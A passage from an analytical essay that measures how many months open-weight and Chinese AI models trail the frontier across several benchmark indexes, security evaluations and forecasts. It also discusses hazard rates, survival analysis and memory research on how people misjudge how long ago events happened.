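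The averaging matters too. In October 2025 the researchers drew one line for the frontier and one for open-weight models, with the date along the bottom and the ECI up the side. They measured the horizontal distance between the lines at each score level and averaged over the levels. An invented case shows what this does. Suppose followers take twelve months to match a release that raised the frontier by two points, and three months to match the next, which raised it by eight. A simple average of the two lags is 7.5 months. Averaged over score levels, it is

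$$\frac{2 \times 12 + 8 \times 3}{10} = 4.8 \text{ months}.$$

A long wait for a small improvement thus has little influence, whereas in an average over days it would have a great deal.

The gap also varied widely. Epoch rated Llama 3.1 405B level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024. That period of near-equality lowers a three-year average considerably. An analyst writing before it, or looking only at GPT-4, would have seen a much longer lag.

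Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the change from three months to four as a gap "widening slightly". The data are consistent with that description but give little evidence for it. Four months is well within the October interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The October figure covers almost three years and the May figure five months, and one averages over score levels while the other averages over days. The October researchers also warned that the gap at the end of their period probably looked too large, because they did not yet have enough results to score new open-weight models such as gpt-oss-120b and MiniMax-M2.

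Epoch re-estimates old models' scores as its index changes, so point gaps from different editions are not quite comparable. GPT-5 scored 150 in both the October 2025 and May 2026 editions, but o3 rose from 144 to 147, which cut the difference between them from about six points to less than three. The October average gap of 7 points (90% interval 0 to 14) and the May average of 8 were therefore measured on different scales.

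### The Artificial Analysis index

A popular alternative to the ECI is the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines a fixed set of benchmarks using chosen weights. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses the index to calculate a lag for each open-weight model that scored higher than all earlier open-weight models. Of 324 models, 23 qualified. Each lag is the time from the release of the first closed model with an equal or higher score to the release of the open-weight model.

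The longest lag in the series is 9.8 months, between Claude 3 Opus and DeepSeek V3, which matched it in December 2024. The shortest is 2.2 months, between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model when yaroslavvb collected the data in June 2026, was 3.4 months behind. On this evidence, the lag has fallen by about two thirds since DeepSeek V3.

The Artificial Analysis series may overstate the initial gap. It uses the index's mid-2026 version for all dates, and yaroslavvb notes that its benchmarks are so hard that early models bunch together at the bottom, where their order is noisy. In Epoch AI's October 2025 ECI scores, DeepSeek V3 scored 132, above the 130 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had led the frontier until 12 September 2024. That puts V3 about three and a half months behind at release, rather than the 9.8 months in the Artificial Analysis series. The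 threshold analysis finds its smallest gap within weeks of the date when the Artificial Analysis series shows its largest.

The two indexes also disagree about recent models. On the Artificial Analysis index, scaling01 put Kimi K3 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the American frontier, compared with 4.4 to 5.3 months on the ECI. Agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis weighting, and scaling01 argues that the index measures everyday usefulness more than general ability. Moonshot's own list of 35 benchmarks for K3 was similarly slanted, with no serious mathematics and no tests of long documents or computer security. On FrontierMath, K3 still scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older.

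The shorter lag, measured by Artificial Analysis, may still be the more relevant one for the many customers who want a programming agent and do not care about research mathematics. It shouldn't be treated as a measure of capability in general, though.

The newest measurement, from Raschka, is of the same kind. It gives a lag of 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026, which is about half R1's 130 days in January 2025.

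The measured lag for open-weight models also applies only to people who have the hardware to run them. Kimi K3 needs about 1.5 terabytes of memory, and according to Tom's Hardware, Mozilla lists a configuration of 64 or more specialised chips for it. On the capability scale in Mozilla's report, the best open-weight model that fits on a single server scores 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on a single graphics processor scores 23 points below. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the frontier within a year. The lag for models that a hobbyist can run at home is likely to be longer than any of the averages for the best open-weight models.

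### Computer security and furniture assembly

Specialised tests can reveal differences that a general average hides. In July 2026, AISI measured computer-security skills with two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a weakness in a program or breaking a cipher, at four levels of difficulty from "technical non-expert" to "expert". Each model had five attempts per task. At every level, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months before it. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

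The second kind of test required a model to carry out a complete 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs per model, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, a lag of just under seven months. AISI's published range of four to seven months comes from GLM-5.2's results on the two kinds of test.

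DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse on the network test than that range suggests. It fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was behind the security frontier at the time, so V4 Pro's lag on this test must be more than seven months. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such tests. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks the security skill for the next step or fails to keep a long plan going.

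Five measurements now exist of how far DeepSeek V4 Pro trails the frontier. The lag is about two months on DeepSeek's own results and on the Artificial Analysis index, five months on AISI's narrow tasks, more than seven months on AISI's network, and eight months in CAISI's evaluation. The results differ because the measurements use different tests and different closed models for comparison.

AISI gave the models equal numbers of tokens, not equal budgets. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task at list prices and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore make far more attempts with V4 Pro, which might shorten its effective lag. AISI also did little to maximize the open-weight models' performance and thinks it slightly underestimated their capabilities.

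Through most of 2025, AISI's internal tests put open-weight models six to ten months behind the frontier. Its comparison over time is one of the better ones because it used a fixed set of 70 tasks. But the open-weight models tested in July 2026 had caught up with models from February or earlier. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came later and produced some of the largest jumps in security skill that AISI had seen. AISI warns that its result cannot be used to predict how soon open-weight models will match those jumps.

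CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest security skills of any open-weight model at its release, but also found it significantly weaker than the best closed American models.

A later estimate, from October 2026, includes the jump. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matched the score the closed frontier had reached six to seven months earlier. He used the Cyber ECI, a specialised version of Epoch's index. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, such versions keep the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index but re-estimate each model's capability using only benchmarks from one field. The security version adds benchmarks that are not in the general index. Epoch AI gathered about fifteen, most of which test whether a model can turn a known weakness into a working attack. It found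 that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend.

AISI's estimate of four to seven months and Barry's of six to seven don't establish that the lag in computer security grew between July and October, because the tests, the trailing models and the methods all differ. Both suggest that the lag in this field was probably above the four-month general average.

A model some months behind the frontier can still do serious damage. In late October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of about $1,000 per release.

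The lag is similar in visual reasoning. On Epoch's test with photographs of IKEA furniture, open-weight models were about seven months behind in September 2026. This is one small benchmark, so the exact number deserves little weight, but the test is very different from the programming tasks on which open-weight models look closest to the frontier.

### Is the lag shrinking, steady or growing?

The table collects the main results. They are not all measurements of the same quantity.

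| Measure | Period or model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| ECI, ties count as a match, average over score levels | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 |
| ECI, ties count as a match, average over days | January to May 2026 | 4 |
| ECI, follower must score higher, average over days | January to May 2026 | 6 |
| Score thresholds, public benchmarks | 2026 | 4–6 |
| Score thresholds, private benchmarks | 2026 | 8–10 |
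| Artificial Analysis index, at release | DeepSeek V3, December 2024 | 9.8 |
| Artificial Analysis index, at release | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 3.4 |
| AISI security tests | January to September 2025 | 6–10 |
| AISI security tests | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4–7 |
| Cyber ECI | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6–7 |
| Furniture assembly | September 2026 | about 7 |

Several comparisons over time show a shrinking lag, including AISI's security results, the Artificial Analysis series and Raschka's two cases. Cloutier and colleagues think that catch-up time halves with each era. Mozilla also reports a shrinking lag, and bases its figure of 4.4 months on data from METR, a research non-profit. METR rates models by the length of task they complete successfully in half of attempts, measured by how long the task takes a human. According to Tom's Hardware, Mozilla calculated that this length doubles every 3.9 months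 for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy.

Other comparisons show that the gap has grown since early 2025. The threshold analysis finds growth on both public and private benchmarks. Mozilla's own report also shows growth, measured in percentage points of benchmark performance instead of months. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* gives the closed models' lead as 8.04 points in January 2024, 0.5 in August 2024, close to zero in February 2025 and 3.3 in 2026. Dborin's average lag over 18 benchmarks, however, stayed flat at just under five months.

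Most of these findings are compatible, because whether the lag has grown or shrunk depends on the starting date. It has clearly shortened since GPT-4, which open-weight models took more than a year to match. But it has often lengthened since January 2025, when R1 had just appeared, because R1 came unusually soon after the first reasoning model.

The choice of benchmarks has nearly as much effect. Cloutier and colleagues change their tests with each era to measure the skills that matter at the time. This is reasonable, but a trailing model can pass such a test while remaining behind in older or less fashionable skills, which the ECI still includes. On scaling01's trend lines, Chinese models overtake American ones on the Artificial Analysis index in late 2027 but never on the ECI.

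The drop in the lag since GPT-4 is well supported, but I don't think a trend in either direction has been established since early 2025. The broad measures are consistent with a roughly steady lag of four to seven months, while coding and agent benchmarks suggest a shorter one and private benchmarks a longer one.

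## Probability theory: when time already waited should change a forecast

Suppose a laboratory released a model five months ago and no rival has matched it. Broad measurements put the lag at roughly four to seven months. A match may be close, but that depends on how the chance of a match changes as the wait goes on, which the average lag alone doesn't show.

### The hazard rate

Statisticians describe this with the hazard rate, the chance that an event happens in the next short period, given that it has not happened yet, divided by the length of the period. Let $T$ be the time from a release to the first match, $f(t)$ its probability density, and $S(t)$ the probability that $T$ is longer than $t$ months. Then

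$$h(t) = \frac{f(t)}{S(t)},$$

and after $t$ months without a match, the chance of one in the next month is

$$1 - \frac{S(t+1)}{S(t)} = 1 - e^{-\int_t^{t+1} h(u)\,du}.$$

For example, suppose 60% of releases are still unmatched after five months and 45% after six. On the day of a release, the chance that a rival will first match it in the sixth month is 15%. Once five months have passed without a match, that chance is 15 out of 60, or 25%, because the releases that rivals matched earlier no longer count.

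A constant hazard is plausible when many independent rivals start their training runs at different times, because the chance of a first match is then about the same in any month that begins without one. The waiting time follows an exponential law, $S(t) = e^{-t/m}$, where $S(t)$ is the probability of no match by time $t$ and $m$ is the mean wait. After five months without a match, the expected remaining wait is still $m$. The starts have to be staggered because the hazards of independent rivals add up. If every rival began a three-month training run on the day of the release, the combined hazard would be close to zero for three months and then rise.

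Development schedules give a reason to expect a rising hazard, because a rival that has to choose a method, train a model and test it is unlikely to finish in the first month and much more likely to finish in the sixth. The Weibull law, $S(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^k}$, is a common choice for this situation. Its hazard rises whenever the shape $k$ is above 1, and with $k = 3$ it rises with the square of the time waited.

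The hazard falls over time when nobody knows how hard a capability is to copy. Suppose half of all new capabilities are easy to copy, with a mean wait of three months, and half are hard, with a mean wait of nine, and the hazard is constant within each group. On the day of a release, the chance of a match within a month is 19%. After five months without a match, the odds are three to one that the capability is a hard one, and the chance of a match in the next month is 15%. The chance falls because the wait is evidence that the capability is hard to copy, not because copying it has become harder. If the possible rates follow a gamma distribution, the waiting time follows the Lomax law, $S(t) = (1 + t/\lambda)^{-\alpha}$, with hazard $\alpha/(\lambda + t)$.

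Some evidence suggests that the hazard is low early on. Epoch AI found that between 2023 and late 2025 Chinese models trailed American ones on the ECI by seven months on average, and never by less than four. But the same gap once reached 14 months, and open-weight developers took 16 months to pass GPT-4. A hazard that rises for some months and then falls, because the remaining cases are the harder ones, would fit both findings. There are far too few cases to estimate the hazard's shape.

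### One dating error under three laws

Anna, from the opening example, believes eight months have passed since the release, but only five have. She knows that the mean wait for a match is six months. The table shows the chance of a match in the next month and the median remaining wait under three probability distributions with that mean.

| Law | Chance at release | Chance after 5 months (true) | Chance after 8 months (believed) | Median further wait after 5 months | Median further wait after 8 months |
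|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 15% | 15% | 15% | 4.2 months | 4.2 months |
| Weibull, shape 3 | 0.3% | 26% | 51% | 1.9 months | 1.0 month |
| Lomax, shape 2 | 27% | 16% | 13% | 4.6 months | 5.8 months |

For the exponential law, the chance for the next month is $1 - e^{-1/6}$ however long the wait has been. A Weibull law with shape 3 and a mean of six months has $\lambda = 6.72$ and $\lambda^3 = 303$, so the chance is $1 - e^{-(6^3 - 5^3)/303}$ after five months and $1 - e^{-(9^3 - 8^3)/303}$ after eight. The Lomax law with the same mean has $\lambda = 6$, so the chance is $1 - (11/12)^2$ after five months and $1 - (14/15)^2$ after eight.

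Anna's three-month error nearly doubles her forecast under the Weibull law, leaves it unchanged under the exponential law, and slightly lowers it under the Lomax law. A dating error affects the forecast only through the hazard she assumes, so someone who overestimates the wait and therefore calls a match overdue has assumed, probably without noticing, that the hazard rises over time.

This example also assumes that Anna remembers the usual interval correctly. If she overestimates every interval by the same proportion, so that her mean rises from 6 months to 9.6, the Weibull chance is only 16% instead of the correct 26%, and she will be too patient. Memory alone would exaggerate her sense of "overdue" only if she overestimated the current wait by a larger proportion than the earlier ones.

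### The gambler's fallacy

A roulette player who bets on red because black has come up six times in a row commits the gambler's fallacy. He acts as if red becomes more likely the longer it fails to come up, when its chance is the same on every spin. In *The "Gambler's Fallacy" in Lottery Play*, Charles Clotfelter and Philip Cook (1993) documented a similar error in Maryland's daily lottery. The money bet on a number dropped sharply after that number won, then recovered over several months, as though players believed the number needed time to become likely again.

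People who call an AI release overdue are often accused of the gambler's fallacy, but the accusation is fair only if the hazard is constant. A roulette wheel is built to make it constant, but laboratories have budgets, training schedules and competitors, and a model that has been in development for a year may well be closer to release than one begun last week. Raising the forecast is a fallacy only when there is no reason to think the hazard rises. Never raising it would be just as bad a rule for a laboratory that has released a model every six months for years.

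In *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition* (2006), Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum tested how well people choose the right rule for everyday durations. They gave people a single number, such as a man's current age, the money a film had taken so far or the years a pharaoh had reigned so far, and asked them to predict the total. They then compared the median answers with the best predictions possible from the true statistics.

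People used different rules for different subjects, and mostly the right ones. For life spans and film running times, which cluster around an average, they predicted something near the average until the given number approached it, and then a little more than the given number. This pattern corresponds to a rising hazard. They predicted that a film's total earnings would be a fixed multiple of its earnings so far, which corresponds to a falling hazard. For the careers of American congressmen, they added a roughly constant number of years to those already served, which corresponds to a constant hazard. So people don't apply the same rule to every wait, at least when they know the subject.

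People predicted the length of pharaohs' reigns poorly. They used a suitable rule, but their predictions were too long, apparently because they overestimated how long pharaohs typically ruled. A commentator who knows that laboratories work to schedules but is wrong about the typical interval would make the same kind of error.

Michael Mozer, Harold Pashler and Hadi Homaei (2008) questioned how much individuals know. Their simulations showed that the median of a crowd could look close to optimal even if each person relied on only a couple of remembered examples. For AI releases, many people can recall only one or two cases, and probably the same ones, such as R1's quick match of o1, so their errors would not average out. Griffiths and Tenenbaum told their participants how much time had passed, so their experiment did not test what happens when people get that number wrong, which is a question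 for memory research.

### Tom Davidson's years already waited

Forecasters have also used elapsed time to help predict when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, meaning roughly a system that can do virtually any intellectual task as well as a person. In *Semi-Informative Priors over AI Timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, asked what someone should believe about when AGI would arrive if they knew little more than how long people had been trying to build it.

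Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession says that after $n$ failures and no successes, the next attempt has a $1/(n+2)$ chance of success. If each year since the founding workshop of AI research in 1956 counts as one attempt, there had been 64 failures by 2020, and the rule would give about a 20% chance of success by 2036. But it would also have given a 50% chance of success in the first year, which is absurdly high for such an ambitious project.

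Davidson's generalised rule lets the forecaster choose the chance $p$ for the first attempt. In its simplest form, the chance after $n$ failures is

$$\frac{1}{1/p + n}.$$

He judged values of $p$ between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 a year most plausible and used 1 in 300 as his central figure, based partly on how often other ambitious research goals had succeeded. After 64 failures, that central figure gives a 1 in 364 chance of success in the next year and about a 4% chance by 2036. The hazard falls over time and has the same form as the Lomax law's.

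Getting the starting date wrong hardly matters here. If serious work had begun in 2000 instead of 1956, the chance by 2036 would rise only from 4.2% to 4.8%, because the failures are added to 300 and having 44 fewer changes the total little. Under Laplace's original rule, the same change would raise the forecast from 20% to 43%. Elapsed time changes a forecast less when the forecaster has a stronger prior belief about the rate.

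One objection is that the forecast depends heavily on the first-year chance, which rests on loosely comparable cases. Changing $p$ from 1 in 300 to 1 in 100 raises the forecast from 4% to 9%. A deeper objection is that years of research are not repeated attempts at the same thing. Researchers keep what they have learned, so the failures of the 1960s may be almost irrelevant to the 2020s. Davidson partly answered this by also counting attempts in researcher-years or in computing power. Both had grown quickly, so each calendar year contained more attempts than the last, and the yearly chance could rise even as the chance per attempt fell. Combining these versions, he estimated a chance of about 8% by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%.

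The method deliberately leaves out direct evidence of how close AI systems were to the goal at the time, so its 2021 estimate is a starting point that later evidence should have changed a lot. The method is even less adequate on its own for forecasting replication lags, because forecasters have dozens of finished cases and regular capability scores. Its updating rule still applies, though. A long wait is evidence against a fast rate, and how much it should change the forecast depends on how much evidence already supported that rate.

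### Gaps that are still open

The finished cases are also biased, because they leave out releases that nobody has matched yet, and slow cases are more likely to be left out.

In an invented example, rivals have matched three of six releases, after 4, 5 and 8 months, while the other three are still unmatched after 6, 9 and 11 months. The three completed lags average 5.7 months. Counting the other three as if they ended today raises the average to 7.2 months, which is still too low because those lags will get longer.

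Survival analysis was developed largely for medical studies, in which some patients are still alive when the study ends. It uses each censored gap as a minimum instead of discarding it. Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published the standard method in 1958. At each time $t_i$ when a match occurs, count the releases $n_i$ that were still unmatched and under observation just before, and the number $d_i$ matched at that time. The estimated share still unmatched at time $t$ is

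$$\hat{S}(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t} \left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right).$$

In the example, six releases are under observation at four months and one is matched, so the estimated share still unmatched is 5/6. At five months, one of the remaining five is matched, which lowers the estimate to 4/6. One release is still unmatched at six months but has no later data, so it drops out of the count. At eight months, one of the remaining three is matched, and the estimate falls to 4/9, or 44%. The median lag is therefore eight months, compared with five among the completed cases. The method gives no estimate beyond 11 months, where the data stop.

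Assuming a constant hazard also gives an estimate of the mean lag. There were three matches in 43 months of combined waiting, or one every 14.3 months. That is two and a half times the average of the completed lags, but with only three matches the estimate is very rough.

Both calculations assume that the reason a gap is still open in the data is unrelated to how long it will last. This assumption can fail for AI benchmarks, because organisers may stop running a benchmark once the leading models saturate it, or may never test the follower that would have closed the gap. One strong follower can also close several gaps on the same day, so ten matches may provide only two or three independent pieces of evidence.

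Epoch's daily averages and the threshold study both avoid the problem of open gaps by looking backward. But neither gives the distribution of waiting times needed to forecast when a rival will match a particular new model.

### Forecast: Chinese models reach Mythos Preview's level around 7 March 2027

Extending a trend line is another way to estimate when Chinese models will match Mythos Preview. In the summer of 2026, scaling01 converted Mythos Preview's score to an ECI of 161, with a 90% range of 158 to 166, and extended a trend line through the best Chinese models. The line reaches 161 on 7 March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview's launch, with a 90% range of 28 December 2026 to 18 June 2027.

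The backward-looking gap at the time was only about five to six months, because Mythos Preview was too far above Kimi K3 to affect it. Using that gap as a forecast would have given a match date of September or October 2026.

However, the forecast is internally inconsistent. scaling01 also extended the trends of two Chinese companies. Moonshot's trend reaches 161 on 23 December 2026, and that of Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, reaches it on 31 December. China reaches the level as soon as one Chinese company does, so the national date should not be later than either of these, but it is more than two months later. Read literally, the national band implies about a 5% chance that a Chinese model reaches 161 by 28 December, while Moonshot's own trend implies better than even odds.

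The assumed pace explains the difference. Kimi K3 scored about 155.5 in mid-July, so reaching 161 by 7 March requires a gain of only 8.5 points a year, whereas scaling01 puts Moonshot's trend at 13.8 points a year and Zhipu's at 16.2. Those company trends may be unusually steep because scaling01 chose companies that had recently done well. But K3 itself gives no sign of a break from the national trend, since its preliminary, unofficial ECI in thezvi's *On Kimi K3* falls exactly on the Chinese trend line.

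The band is also too narrow to serve as a range for the actual date. It treats the target of 161 as exact, but at 8.5 points a year from K3, a target of 158 would move the date to about the end of October 2026, and a target of 166 would move it to October 2027. The band also covers only uncertainty about the trend line. It doesn't account for individual models that score above or below it, or for variation in when developers release them.

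By early December 2026, the national band had not yet opened, and no ECI is known for the two obvious candidates, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen4 Max. The indirect evidence is mixed. On the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which is meant for comparisons over time, Raschka gives K3.1 Pro 337 points and Claude Fable 5 about 323. scaling01 estimates that Fable 5 is roughly as capable as Mythos Preview. If so, K3.1 Pro would have reached the target by 4 November at the latest, seven months after Mythos Preview's launch. But an index from the same company had made K3 look three to four months closer to the frontier than the ECI did.

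Users saw no such lead over Fable 5. On Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous answers, K3.1 Pro had 1,483 points in late November and Fable 5 had 1,504, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). On the usual scale for such ratings, voters would prefer K3.1 Pro to Fable 5 about 47% of the time. But Arena measures preference more than capability, and its voters also ranked the older Kimi K3 slightly above K3.1 Pro, within the margin of error.

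Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, wrote in December that the ECI consistently showed China "nowhere close to catching up". The forecast could still be correct, because the American frontier had advanced since April and a Chinese model could reach 161 and still be well behind it.

This kind of trend forecast implies a hazard that rises steeply once the band opens. If 18 June 2027 passes without a match, anyone who still trusts the trend line will think a match is extremely overdue. It would be better to doubt the line, because a miss that long is evidence that the pace has slowed or that the target was higher than 161. As the wait goes on, the forecast chance of a match soon can therefore rise for several months and then fall.

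### Forecast: no gap at all on 3 December 2026

Dborin, of the AI company Doubleword, made his straight-line forecast about six months before that date. He based it on a gap that had been shrinking on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index since the summer of 2024. His own check of 18 separate benchmarks had already undermined the forecast. Open-weight models had gone from 15 months behind to one or two on the coding index, but the gap had grown moderately on most of the other benchmarks.

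There is also a reason to distrust the method whatever the data. Write $F$ and $O$ for the frontier and open-weight scores as before, and treat them as smooth curves. If $g$ is the backward-looking gap and $s = t - g(t)$ is the date when the frontier stood at today's open-weight level, then

$$g'(t) = 1 - \frac{O'(t)}{F'(s)}.$$

The gap shrinks only while open-weight models improve faster than frontier models did when they passed the same scores. Followers can do this for a while by copying what the leader has already done. But they have less left to copy as the gap approaches zero, and a straight-line extrapolation of the gap doesn't account for this.

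Dborin's date was also fragile. In yaroslavvb's data from the same index, a straight line through the lags of DeepSeek V3 and GLM-5.2 reaches zero in late March 2027, nearly four months later.

On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the index with a new version in which 60% of the weight goes to tests with private questions or withheld answers. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 3 points behind the leader on the old version and 12 behind on the new one, with 46 points against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5, although the models had not changed. Moonshot had not yet released the weights for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the best downloadable models scored 32, below Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5.

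The gap had not closed by 3 December. Claude Fable 5.2 led the Progress Index with 368 points, and K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by Raschka's count. Amazon had released the weights of its Ergo model two days earlier, close to the date in Dborin's title, but Ergo was 175 days behind. On the Intelligence Index, K3.1 Pro still trailed the best closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). According to the article's headline, the model got there "within 93 days", but the lag at release was 64 days.

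The straight line had predicted zero and the 18-benchmark average just under five months. The 93 days fell between them, but were measured on a different index from either. An open-weight developer did lead on one of the nine tests in the rebuilt Intelligence Index. K3.1 Pro had the highest score of any model in October, 67%, on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which makes up 10% of the index and counts towards its coding score.

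## Memory experiments: how people date public events and how distant they feel

Most people judge from memory how long ago an AI release was, instead of checking the date. Psychologists have spent decades studying such judgements about plane crashes, resignations, university talks and holidays, but not about AI releases.

The experiments use two measures that are easy to confuse. An estimated date is when a person thinks an event happened, given as a calendar date or a number of weeks ago. Felt distance is how long ago the event feels, usually rated on a scale from very recent to very distant. A person can feel that GPT-4 launched a lifetime ago and still correctly date the launch to March 2023.

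### Reconstructing a date

People rarely remember exactly when something happened. In *If My Memory Serves Me Well*, a researcher tested their own memory of the past 24 years and could give the exact date of slightly over 2% of the events. *When did this happen?* (Neusar and Rubínová, 2022) reports that other studies of personal events have found higher figures, but still under 20%. When people think they know the date, they are right about 80% of the time.

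When people don't remember a date, they work it out from whatever else they remember. Knowing their usual routine may give them part of the date, such as the day of the week. For example, a man who remembers taking a phone call on the way to his Wednesday volleyball practice knows the day but not the week. He can narrow it down further using a landmark, an event whose date he knows.

Suppose someone tries to date the launch of GPT-4. They remember that ChatGPT already existed, which rules out anything before the end of November 2022, and that they discussed GPT-4 with colleagues at a job they left in June 2023. That leaves about six months, so they might guess March because it is near the middle. March is right, but they would have made the same guess if OpenAI had launched the model in January or May.

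Neusar and Rubínová looked for signs that a remembered date is likely to be accurate. In their first study, the partners of 78 participants secretly kept a diary of the participants' lives for six weeks. The participants then thought aloud while dating about 20 of these events each, from three to eleven weeks after they happened. In the second study, 40 participants each dated about 25 events from three to five years earlier, which their partners had found in personal records. In both studies, participants were more accurate when they felt confident, when they seemed to know the date outright, or when they connected the event directly with a landmark. An engineer who remembers that GPT-4 came out the week she changed jobs is therefore more likely to date it accurately than one who says "a year and a half ago, maybe".

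### How large the errors are, and which way they run

Rubin and Baddeley (1989), in *Telescoping is not time compression*, had psychologists date departmental talks from a two-year period. Their errors grew by 0.4 days for every day since the talk, and the results were similar for talks they had given themselves. If people remember AI releases about as well as the psychologists remembered talks, they would misdate a five-month-old release by about two months and a two-year-old release by nearly ten.

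People date some events much more accurately. *Investigating the effect of recall period on estimates of inpatient out-of-pocket expenditure* reports a survey of Vietnamese households in which respondents placed 70% of their hospital payments in the correct month. They had forgotten most of the other payments and misdated few. A hospital bill is personal and expensive, whereas an AI release is probably more like a talk for most people.

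Errors of this size can cancel out across a group. If half the group dates an event 60 days too early and the other half 60 days too late, the typical error is 60 days but the average date is right. Psychologists call errors that consistently go in one direction telescoping. In forward telescoping, people date an event as more recent than it was, and in backward telescoping they date it as older.

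Janssen, Chessa and Murre (2006), in *Memory for time*, found both. Their participants showed a small backward telescoping effect for recent news events and a large forward one for remote events. Wikenigma's *Telescoping effect* quotes the article's more exact description:

- People on average made almost no errors with events from the last 100 days.
- They placed events from 100 to 1,000 days earlier too far back.
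- They were about right again at around three years.
- They placed events more than 1,000 days old too near the present.

A later study, *Multidimensional assessment of time perception along the continuum of Alzheimer's Disease*, reproduced only half of this pattern. Every group of participants showed more forward telescoping for public events over a year old than for newer ones, but the researchers found no backward telescoping for recent events. They note that they recorded only which broad period a participant chose, so they could easily have missed a small shift of days or months. Forward telescoping of old events is therefore better supported, but backward telescoping of recent events matters more for judging whether a release is overdue.

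Janssen and colleagues also varied the answer format. One group gave calendar dates such as "July 2004", another said how long ago the event was, such as "3 weeks ago", and the rest could choose. Calendar dates were more accurate, but participants preferred to say how long ago a news event had happened.

One plausible reason for the difference is that landmarks come with calendar dates, so answering "how long ago" requires an extra subtraction, and people tend to round the result. Claims that a release is overdue depend on elapsed time, which people naturally use for news but estimate less accurately than dates. A forecaster who can't look up the date would probably do better to recall the release month first and then count forward.

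### Do better-known events seem more recent?

Brown, Rips and Shevell (1982), in *Temporal Judgments About Natural Events*, proposed that people judge an event's age partly by how much they can remember about it. They called this the accessibility principle and developed it in a better-known 1985 article. Judging this way often works, because memories fade and an event remembered in detail is usually recent. But people also remember a lot about events that were striking or that the press covered heavily, so those events seem more recent than they were.

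Their first experiment used 19 pairs of events from 1973 to 1980. The events in each pair were of the same kind and happened at nearly the same time, but independent judges had rated one as more memorable. For example, one DC-10 airliner crashed in Chicago in May 1979 and another in Antarctica that November. Fifteen people of student age heard all 38 events in random order and rated how recent each was, from 0 for old to 9 for recent. They gave the Chicago crash 7.1 and the Antarctic crash 5.5, although the Antarctic crash happened six months later.

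The more memorable events scored 5.7 on average and the others 5.1. Across the whole set, ratings rose by very roughly 0.6 points for each year closer to the present, so being more memorable raised an event's rating about as much as being a year more recent. The difference fell just short of the usual threshold for significance in the strictest of the three statistical tests, which allowed for chance variation among people and events at once.

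In the ratings for individual events, the more memorable event seemed more recent in 10 of the 12 newest pairs but only 2 of the 7 oldest. Spiro Agnew's resignation as US vice-president in October 1973 scored 3.0, while Nelson Rockefeller's much less famous resignation as governor of New York, two months later, scored 4.5. With so few pairs, this pattern may be chance, or people who barely remembered the old events may have put them near the middle of the scale.

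In a second experiment, Brown and colleagues took 40 events from newspaper front pages between 4 and 11 January 1982. Some participants wrote down everything they could remember about each event, while others rated how recent it was. Separate groups of 15 did this within a week of the last event, about two weeks later and about two months later. The more facts the first set of participants recalled about an event, the more recent it seemed to the others. The rank correlation (1 would mean identical orderings) was 0.80 in the first week and 0.68 after two months.

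The events' true dates predicted the ratings much less well, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.41. All 40 events came from the front pages of about one week, so even people with good memories would struggle to order them. Still, the comparison shows how much people rely on familiarity when dates are this close together, as they are for many AI releases.

**Repetition.** In *An illusion of time caused by repeated experience*, Sherman and Yousif found the opposite effect. Fifty participants saw a series of 250 pictures of objects, with some objects appearing up to five times, and then marked on a timeline when they had first seen each object. The researchers compared each repeated object with the one-time object that came immediately before it. Participants remembered the repeated objects better but placed their first appearance up to 22% further back on the timeline.

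Another 50 participants chose which of the two objects they had seen first. They picked the repeated one 78% of the time, although it was always the wrong answer. The effect also appeared when Sherman and Yousif spread the pictures over five days and tested people the following week. By then the 60 participants as a group could no longer reliably put the pictures in order, but 47 of them still placed the repeated ones too early.

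The conflict with Brown and colleagues may come partly from a difference in the questions asked. In a small pilot study with 15 participants, Sherman and Yousif asked when each object had last appeared, and 14 of them placed the repeated objects too late instead of too early. Repetition may thus make the first encounter seem earlier and the last one seem later. People who are asked how recent the Chicago crash was might be thinking of the latest coverage of it.

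This ambiguity is worse for AI models because people keep using them after they are released. Someone who read about R1 last week and is asked when it came out may base the answer partly on that recent reading rather than on the release.

### Boundaries, guesses and what tells them apart

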